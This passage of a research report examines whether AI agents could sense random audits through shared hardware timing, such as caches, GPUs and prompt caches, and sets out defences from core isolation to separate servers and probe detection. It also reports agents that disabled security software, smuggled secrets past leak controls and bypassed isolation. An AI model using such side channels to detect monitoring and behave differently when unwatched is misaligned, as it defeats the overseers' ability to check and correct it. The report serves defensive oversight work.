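uGen ran on machines that its researchers had prepared for the tests, and nobody has shown that its programs would work beside other customers' programs on a busy server. This gap is common in the field. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, with a fourth colleague, reviewed 83 papers on side-channel attacks that leading conferences published between 2014 and 2024. Noise was relevant to 81 of them. Thirty didn't test its effect at all, and another 21 did so only partly. Fourteen of the 83 papers used only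 highly controlled or simplified set-ups, and 17 tested a single platform although their claims called for more.

The review covers attacks by human researchers and leaves out papers devoted to Spectre and similar attacks, so it is more relevant to uGen's Prime+Probe results than to its Spectre results. It also doesn't measure how much success rates fall on busy machines. In the cases described earlier, noise on Cloud Run made existing methods of preparing a cache attack far less reliable, but *Rain* still worked on a heavily loaded server.

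uGen's 70% to 80% for Prime+Probe therefore can't be turned into an estimate for a shared server. Other programs could easily hide a difference of five clock cycles in a single reading. On a quiet server that runs only one agent and its monitor, the published rates could be a better guide.

### Evaluations of the latest models

No published system card or evaluator report appears to test whether a current frontier model can detect another program through shared hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports results from three sets of challenges. On the set that uses real products, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the reported results concerns hardware timing, and the discoveries Irregular describes are software flaws, for instance in a database system and a browser.

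Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 highlights four cyber evaluations (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), all of which concern software flaws. Anthropic may have run hardware tests that it hasn't published.

A model could do well on the two hardware security benchmarks described in *CESBench* (2026) without measuring anything on a real machine. One grades hardware designs in simulation, and the other checks whether models refuse requests, including requests about side-channel attacks.

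Current models would very likely beat the 20% that GPT-4o reached unaided on Spectre, since models have become much better at attacking software. It is unknown how much better they would be at sensing a monitor.

### Initiative: trying it without being asked

In uGen, ProcReverser and SCAgent, people told the agents what to look for. No published case appears to show an agent timing shared hardware on its own initiative to find out whether a monitor was running.

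Agents have taken other security-related actions that nobody requested. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, agents given routine jobs in a simulated company network, such as researching documents and maintaining backups, looked for and exploited vulnerabilities. Some gained extra privileges to disable security software, and some got secrets past a leak-prevention system by hiding them in other data. Irregular attributes this partly to common patterns in how the agents were prompted. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier also describes models bypassing controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

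These cases make it harder to assume that an agent will stay within its task, but they are only indirect evidence about audits. An agent has an obvious reason to act when a security program blocks its work, but a silent audit blocks nothing, so the agent would first have to suspect that it might exist.

Models sometimes reason in writing about how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls "verbalized metagaming". A model that does this might look for signs of an audit. It would probably start with file names, logs and the wording of the task, which are much easier to read than cache timings. Removing those clues could make timing relatively more attractive.

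The lack of a documented case is also weak evidence that agents never do it, because few operators are likely to look for this behaviour. The system card warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

### Use: behaving differently because of the result

The best evidence that models change their behaviour comes from written signs of an audit, which reduced misbehaviour by both GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the tests described earlier. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written notice with a reported delay, the effect was not statistically significant. A written notice may also work partly by reminding the model of the rules, which a delay of a few milliseconds cannot do.

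No published experiment has had an agent take its own hardware measurement, infer from it whether an audit was running, and then decide whether to break a rule. Such an agent would have to act on an uncertain measurement, and the mixed evidence on deterrence gives little reason to expect a real model to weigh the chance of an audit consistently.

A person or a more capable agent could write a timing program once, and injected text could tell the audited agent to run it and how to use the result. An auditor who relies on the agent's lack of skill or curiosity is therefore also assuming that nobody else will provide the program or the instructions.

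## How much separation an auditor needs

An auditor can respond to these leaks by changing the audit, for instance with a fresh coin for every call, or by moving the monitor further away from the agent. This table compares the main cases so far:

| Case | What the two sides shared | What an observer could learn | What closed the leak | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATIN (phone monitor) | Processor cores | That a check had begun | Nothing, but each check ended before the software could react | Violations too brief to leave a trace |
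| iCORE (phone monitor) | Outer cache, path to memory | Perhaps how much the monitor reads | A monitor that never stops | Changes in the monitor's load |
| Zhu and colleagues (e-mail agent) | One process, with timestamps | Whether an audit ran | A fresh coin for every call | The machine's total load |
| Cloud Run | Last-level cache | Most bits of a signing secret | No fix tested | The whole leak |
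| *Rain* | A core, and a hypervisor with access to all memory | Another customer's data | Keeping customers' memory out of the hypervisor's reach | The presence of other virtual machines |
| Fu and colleagues (GPU) | GPU time slices | The agent's approval rule | A second GPU or MIG instance | Other leaks between GPUs and between instances |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues (MIG) | Page counters, GPU driver | Which model another instance ran | No fix tested | The whole leak |
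| Two GPUs in one server | Memory controller | When a model ran and how long its replies were | Separate memory controllers | Network, disks, sometimes the driver |

Only the e-mail experiment measured random audits of an AI agent. In the other cases, the risk to audits is inferred from leaks between other kinds of programs.

Hardware separation matters most when checks run before commit and cover only a random sample of actions. If the monitor checks every action, or if the audit runs after commit and selects each action independently at random, there is no random selection that the agent could usefully sense.

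### The sandboxes coding agents run in

Coding agents usually run in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network connections they can reach. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), sorts 39 papers on such limits into 17 categories, none of which is about side channels. Researchers have mostly tested whether an agent can break out of a sandbox or get around its rules, and have rarely compared sandbox designs on the same test.

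Many agent sandboxes use runc, a program that starts containers on Linux. Containers on one machine share its kernel and, by default, its caches and memory bandwidth. A monitor in one container can therefore affect how fast an agent's code runs in another, even though their files are separate.

An agent in a weak sandbox may also not need timing to detect an audit. Rashidi describes a flaw in runc, since fixed, that let a specially made container reach the host's files. An agent that escaped this way might read the monitor's logs. Closing such holes should come before any work on caches.

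DeltaBox, one of the sandboxes in the survey, could also help an auditor. It saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, so saving or restoring the agent's state takes less than 10 ms. An operator could send these snapshots to a monitor on another machine, but would have to take them in every episode, because snapshots taken only for audits would reveal to the agent that it was being audited.

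### Separate cores and divided caches

The first step is to keep the agent and the monitor from running on the same core at the same time. Two threads on one core share too much for software to separate, so an operator has to turn off simultaneous multithreading or give both threads to either the agent or the monitor. Giving the monitor its own core leaves the machine with one fewer core for other work, and the monitor can still leak information through the shared cache and memory, as in the e-mail experiment.

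Operating systems can divide a shared cache by page colouring, which Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, explain and test. A memory page's physical address limits which cache sets its data can occupy. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same "colour". If the operating system gives the agent and the monitor pages of different colours, neither can evict the other's data. With a cache of size S, w lines in each set and pages of size P, the number of colours is

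S / (w × P)

With 4 KB pages, a 256 KB cache with eight lines per set has eight colours, so the agent might get six and the monitor two. Some processors can also divide the cache in hardware.

Partitioning the cache leaves each side with less of it. On an ARM chip, Ge and colleagues gave benchmark programs half the cache, and most slowed by less than 1%. The worst slowed by 6.5%, or by 2.5% with three quarters of the cache. On an Intel chip, most programs slowed by less than 2%. Other designs can slow programs more. *CacheGuardian* cites worst-case overheads of 12–15% for DAWG, a hardware partitioning scheme. The two sides also can't share a single copy of a program or library in memory, which increases memory use.

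Colouring stopped a real attack in which a program on another core could follow the cache activity of the encryption program GnuPG closely enough to work out the secret key. With colouring on, the attacking program detected no activity.

Dividing the cache between programs doesn't fully separate them if they use the same kernel. Ge and colleagues had one program make different system calls while another, confined to a different part of the cache, watched the cache sets the kernel used to handle those calls. This covert channel carried 395 bits per second. A monitor also makes system calls when it opens files and writes logs, so the same channel could reveal its work, though less clearly than it reveals a deliberate signal. Giving each program its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak to almost nothing, but containers can't use this fix because they share a kernel.

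### Time protection

Colouring can't divide the innermost caches or the tables a core uses to predict a program's next steps. If the agent and the monitor take turns on a core, each inherits whatever the other left there. Ge and colleagues proposed "time protection", a set of measures that an operating system applies whenever it switches between the two:

1. It flushes the core's private caches and prediction tables.
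2. It switches to a separate copy of the kernel, and accesses the little data that the copies still share in a fixed way.
3. It waits until the longest possible flush would have finished, because a flush takes longer when the previous program has written more data.
4. It blocks interrupts that belong to the other side, so that neither can set a timer to go off during the other's turn.

The larger caches are divided by colour instead, because emptying them is slow. On the Intel chip, switching away from a program took 30 microseconds with time protection and 271 with a full flush. Waiting for the longest flush raised the time with protection to 58.8 microseconds, about 0.6% of a 10 ms turn. In a test with a hostile program on the same core, the worst total slowdown was 5.5%. One program on the ARM chip ran 2% faster than without protection, because its neighbour could no longer evict its data.

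Ge and colleagues measured the leakage that remained with cooperating senders, in thousandths of a bit per reading. On the Intel chip, the leak through the innermost data cache fell from 4,000 to 0.6, which is no more than noise would produce. The leak through the second-level cache fell from 2,700 to 50.5, which was still a real leak. The likely cause was the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. Switching off the part of the prefetcher that fetches data reduced the leak to 6.4.

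A leak of about 0.05 bits is large for an audit coin, though it would be small for an encryption key. By Zhu and colleagues' conversion, a reading with 0.0505 bits of information about the coin could give an audit distinguishability (D_A) of up to 0.33 at an audit rate of 20%, and one with 0.0064 bits could give up to 0.12. A monitor doing ordinary work would probably reveal less than these senders did, but the agent might take many readings.

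Time protection hides what the monitor does during its turn, but not whether it takes one. As on a time-sliced GPU, the system also has to reserve that turn in every episode and leave it empty when there is nothing to check. Reserving 10 ms in every 100 ms would use a tenth of the core's time, whatever the audit rate.

Main memory is another gap, because an agent only has to notice that the monitor is busy, and the two-GPU experiments showed that delays in main memory can reveal this. Ge and colleagues had earlier thought a side channel through the memory bus was probably infeasible, since bandwidth alone doesn't reveal which addresses a program uses, but an agent doesn't need the addresses. To stop two programs from signalling through the bus, they assume that the programs never run at the same time, even on different cores.

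### What the seL4 proofs cover

Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4, a small operating system kernel known for computer-checked proofs that its code meets its specification and keeps programs' data apart. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) states that the proofs about information flow explicitly leave out timing channels. Those proofs do assume a scheduler that gives each side a fixed turn in a fixed order, which a hidden audit would also need.

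The proof for time protection was still unfinished in September 2026, when the seL4 Summit (2026) listed a talk on "ongoing efforts" to verify it. The slides, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection* (2026), cover this work and new ways for protected programs to exchange messages. These messages matter for audits because a monitor has to receive the agent's actions somehow, and a message's arrival time can itself carry information.

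One open step concerns the memory addresses the kernel uses. In *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*, Liang starts from a version of seL4 written in Haskell and asks how to prove that the C version, which is the one that runs, also stays within its partition. Proving that the two versions give the same results isn't enough, because they could do so using different addresses.

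Even a finished proof would depend on the processor. According to Sison's (2026) abstract on the project, the proofs rely entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which lists what the chip must guarantee. If the operating system can't reset part of the chip, as with the Intel prefetcher, no proof about the operating system's code can close the leak. An auditor can use the techniques today, but they haven't yet been proven to work.

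### Separate GPUs and memory paths

If the monitor is a language model, a shared GPU can leak signals too, not just a shared processor. A separate GPU or MIG instance removes the leak through time slices, but other signals can cross between MIG instances. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a program in one instance sent a message by varying its power use, and a program in another read it from the power reading for the whole board. This required no special privileges, so an operator who relies on MIG should at least keep the agent from reading the board's power use.

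A dedicated GPU is expensive if the monitor checks only a few episodes, but one monitor GPU can serve many agents as long as none of them can run code on it.

Two GPUs may still share main memory. In the two-GPU experiments, using separate memory controllers almost eliminated the resulting delay. Separate memory paths also worked in Fu and colleagues' FPGA replays, where the observer's accuracy fell from 81% with a shared path to 46%, no better than guessing.

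The drawback is that neither side can use the other's spare memory without bringing back the leak. Limiting each core's memory bandwidth is a weaker alternative. Intel offers such limits, but Ge and colleagues point out that they are approximate and don't prevent covert channels.

### A separate server

Putting the monitor on another server removes the shared caches, memory controllers and GPU drivers. The operator has to pay for a second machine, though that machine can monitor many agents. This seems the safest default for a random check that must finish before commit, because the operator doesn't have to list every component that two programs might share.

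Which machine flips the coin to select episodes matters as much as which machine runs the check. If the agent's server flips it and sends only the selected episodes to the monitor, the extra reading and network traffic could reveal which episodes were selected. A better design sends every episode's record to the monitor's server and flips the coin there. This is practical because 100,000 tokens of English text take up only about half a megabyte.

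Two leaks can remain after the monitor moves to its own server. If the agent waits for a verdict, a slow reply still reveals an audit, so the monitor's server has to send its replies at times that don't depend on whether an audit ran. Audits may also slow down something that both servers use, such as a disk system or a network link.

Renting machines in the cloud doesn't guarantee this separation. On Amazon's EC2, some machine sizes can share the outermost cache. Customers can pay for dedicated machines. But *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)*, by Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues, notes that this isn't possible on services such as AWS Fargate, which run containers without letting customers choose the server.

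These protections separate one customer from another, while an agent and its monitor often belong to the same customer. Cloud Run, for example, puts different customers on different servers, but this doesn't keep one customer's own containers apart. An operator therefore has to check that the agent and monitor run on different physical machines.

### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that even the server's owner cannot read it. It can also use remote attestation to prove to an outsider which software it is running. These features seem well suited to a monitor on someone else's computer, because an auditor could confirm that the right monitor is running and keep the monitor's instructions secret.

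Encryption doesn't hide how a program uses the hardware. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel, AMD and ARM explicitly exclude leaks through caches and page tables (the records of where each page of memory is) from the threats their designs address. The makers leave it to whoever writes the software to deal with these leaks. The server's owner can track a program's memory use in steps of 4 KB through the page tables and 64 bytes through the cache.

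Zhang and colleagues built a toolkit that records such traces on AMD's version, SEV-SNP, and tested three kinds of privacy software with it, all of which leaked. In one test, a program inside the protected machine deliberately passed data to the server's owner at 497 kilobits per second. The maintainers of the affected projects acknowledged the problem.

On the AMD systems that *SNPeek* studied, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which the owner can see. This leak is especially bad for an audit coin. If a monitor stored its coin at a fixed address and nothing around it changed, the owner would see two encrypted values and could guess that the rarer one meant an audit. AMD has planned a fix for its newer Zen 5 processors, but the standard Linux software for running virtual machines did not yet support it when *SNPeek* appeared. Intel and ARM don't let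 the owner read the encrypted memory.

The server's owner also decides when each virtual machine runs and handles its input and output, so it can see that a monitor has started work without using a side channel. If the inspected company owns the server, a confidential virtual machine can protect the monitor's data, but it can hide the result of the coin flip only if the monitor behaves the same way in every episode.

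An agent in a neighbouring virtual machine has far less power than the owner. It can't change page tables or read encrypted memory. But it may still share a cache with the monitor, and encryption doesn't prevent that.

### A monitor on the agent's inference server

An operator might run the monitor and the agent through the same inference server, the software that receives prompts and runs the models. The agent's replies may then slow down during a check, as they may on a shared GPU.

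The server may also reveal audits through its prompt cache. Processing a long prompt takes time, so servers store the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. A reply that starts unusually quickly shows that someone has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes how attackers with ordinary access can use this timing to recover other users' prompts piece by piece.

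An agent may find a monitor's prompt easier to recognise than a stranger's, because it might consist of published instructions followed by the agent's own record, all of which the agent could know. If the agent can send that text to the same model, a fast reply would suggest that an audit had taken place. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with a monitor.

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's defence, keeps the shared cache but limits how much anyone can learn from it. It counts how many new continuations users try after a sensitive beginning. When the count passes a limit, it delays the replies so that they look as if nothing had been stored. It delays every word of a reply by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the following ones in a burst. The GPU can work on other requests in the meantime. In tests with three families of models, Mirage made three known attacks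 about as successful as guessing.

Mirage relies on an attacker needing many guesses to recover a long secret. But an audit coin is a single bit, and an agent that already knows the monitor's prompt might need only one request to learn it. Mirage deliberately leaves the first few requests unprotected, so it would probably react too late. It also doesn't cover hardware side channels.

Giving the monitor its own prompt cache would be a better fit. Yan and Zhang argue against separate caches for general use because they slow everyone down. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the median wait for the first word rose by about 45% at moderate load. But an operator would only need to isolate the monitor, which could still reuse its own earlier results. This would close the leak through stored prompts, but not the leak through slowdowns on a busy server.

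### Detecting an agent that probes

An auditor can also look for signs that an agent is taking measurements. PDM, the system that Daneshmand and colleagues built, lets a cloud customer do this without the provider's help. It runs an extra thread inside the program it protects, and this thread regularly times reads of the program's own memory. Unexpectedly slow reads suggest that someone is pushing the program's data out of the cache, while unexpectedly fast ones suggest that an attack like Spectre has loaded the data.

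On AWS Fargate, PDM detected at least 98.63% of attacks and raised false alarms in at most 0.83% of cases without one. It slowed standard benchmarks by no more than 2.47%. These are good results, but the meaning of an alarm depends on how common probing is. Applying the two limits to 100,000 checks gives:

| Checks during which an agent is probing | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
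|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 986 | 822 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 829 | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 830 | 1.2% |

If probing is rare, nearly all alarms are false. Over an episode with 100 independent checks, about 57% of honest agents would set off at least one alarm, so an auditor couldn't treat every alarm as a violation. On Daneshmand and colleagues' quieter test system, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.13%. If probing occurred in one check in 1,000, 43% of alarms on that system would be real.

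Requiring two alarms in a row would help if false alarms were independent. At one in 1,000, the chance that a double alarm is real would then be 93%. But a busy neighbour could cause several false alarms in succession, so the true figure would be lower. PDM takes a similar approach: a fast detector triggers mild protection, and a slower one then either cancels it or takes stronger measures. This suits a server that a false alarm would slow only slightly, but it is less suitable for an auditor if an alarm leads to an accusation.

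PDM also detects only some of the ways to sense a monitor. It looks for changes in which of the protected program's data is cached, and Daneshmand and colleagues list contention inside a core among the attacks it can't detect. They found that of 169 attack papers from the past decade, 28% were about Spectre and 37% were about caches. The remaining third or so used other methods. An agent that timed a GPU or the path to main memory might not trigger PDM.

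The detector could make the monitor more visible. Its thread constantly reads memory, and if it ran only during audits, that activity would be another sign of an audit. To avoid this, the detector would have to run all the time.

*CacheGuardian* proposes a detector in the cache hardware. It looks for a core that fills a cache set, waits for another core to use the set, and checks it again. If a core does this often enough within a millisecond, the cache restricts only that core. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the design reduced the success rate of attacks by a factor of up to 256, and ordinary programs ran 2.26% faster on average because the attacker could no longer disturb them. No chip with this design exists yet. The detector also relies on the attacker measuring frequently, as stealing a key requires. Noticing a monitor that runs for several seconds may take far fewer measurements.

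Detection is therefore better as a second line of defence, which can give an operator a reason to read an agent's code and logs.

### When the inspected party owns the building

Separation is hardest to arrange when the owner of the system being inspected also controls the building. This could happen if one country inspects another's data centers under an international agreement on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, examined such a case in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper assumes that inspectors tap the network cables to record what goes in and out of the AI chips. The owner might try to smuggle data past the taps, for example by radio, by sound, or through the power lines or cooling water.

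The proposal is about information leaving the monitored computers without the inspectors' knowledge. It doesn't address the opposite leak, in which the owner or its AI learns what the inspectors are doing.

The defences limit how fast a hidden channel can be. A channel with a range of frequencies B can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + signal/noise)

bits per second. To hold a 1 GHz channel to 1 kilobit per second, the inspectors have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. They can weaken it with metal enclosures and filters and raise the noise with jammers. Sensors and surprise inspections discourage the owner from using a stronger signal. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cost of the monitored computers. That figure comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system.

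The proposal's target of a few kilobits per second is slow enough for its purpose. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the result of an audit coin flip is a single bit, which would get through in a fifth of a millisecond, so a building that meets this standard could still leak every flip.

Surprise inspections also depend on keeping the selection secret. If a fraction p of the servers contain hidden equipment and inspectors open n at random, they find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming they recognise the equipment when they see it. For p = 5%, opening 59 servers gives a 95% chance. As with the company controls in the first section, the chance drops to zero if the owner knows the selection in advance.

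Random checks of the recorded traffic face a similar problem. The owner will probably not want confidential data to leave the site, so the inspectors may have to analyse it there, on equipment whose power use and heat the owner can measure. They could run that equipment at a constant load to hide the checks, but it would be simpler to record all the traffic, make the records impossible to alter, and only then draw the sample.
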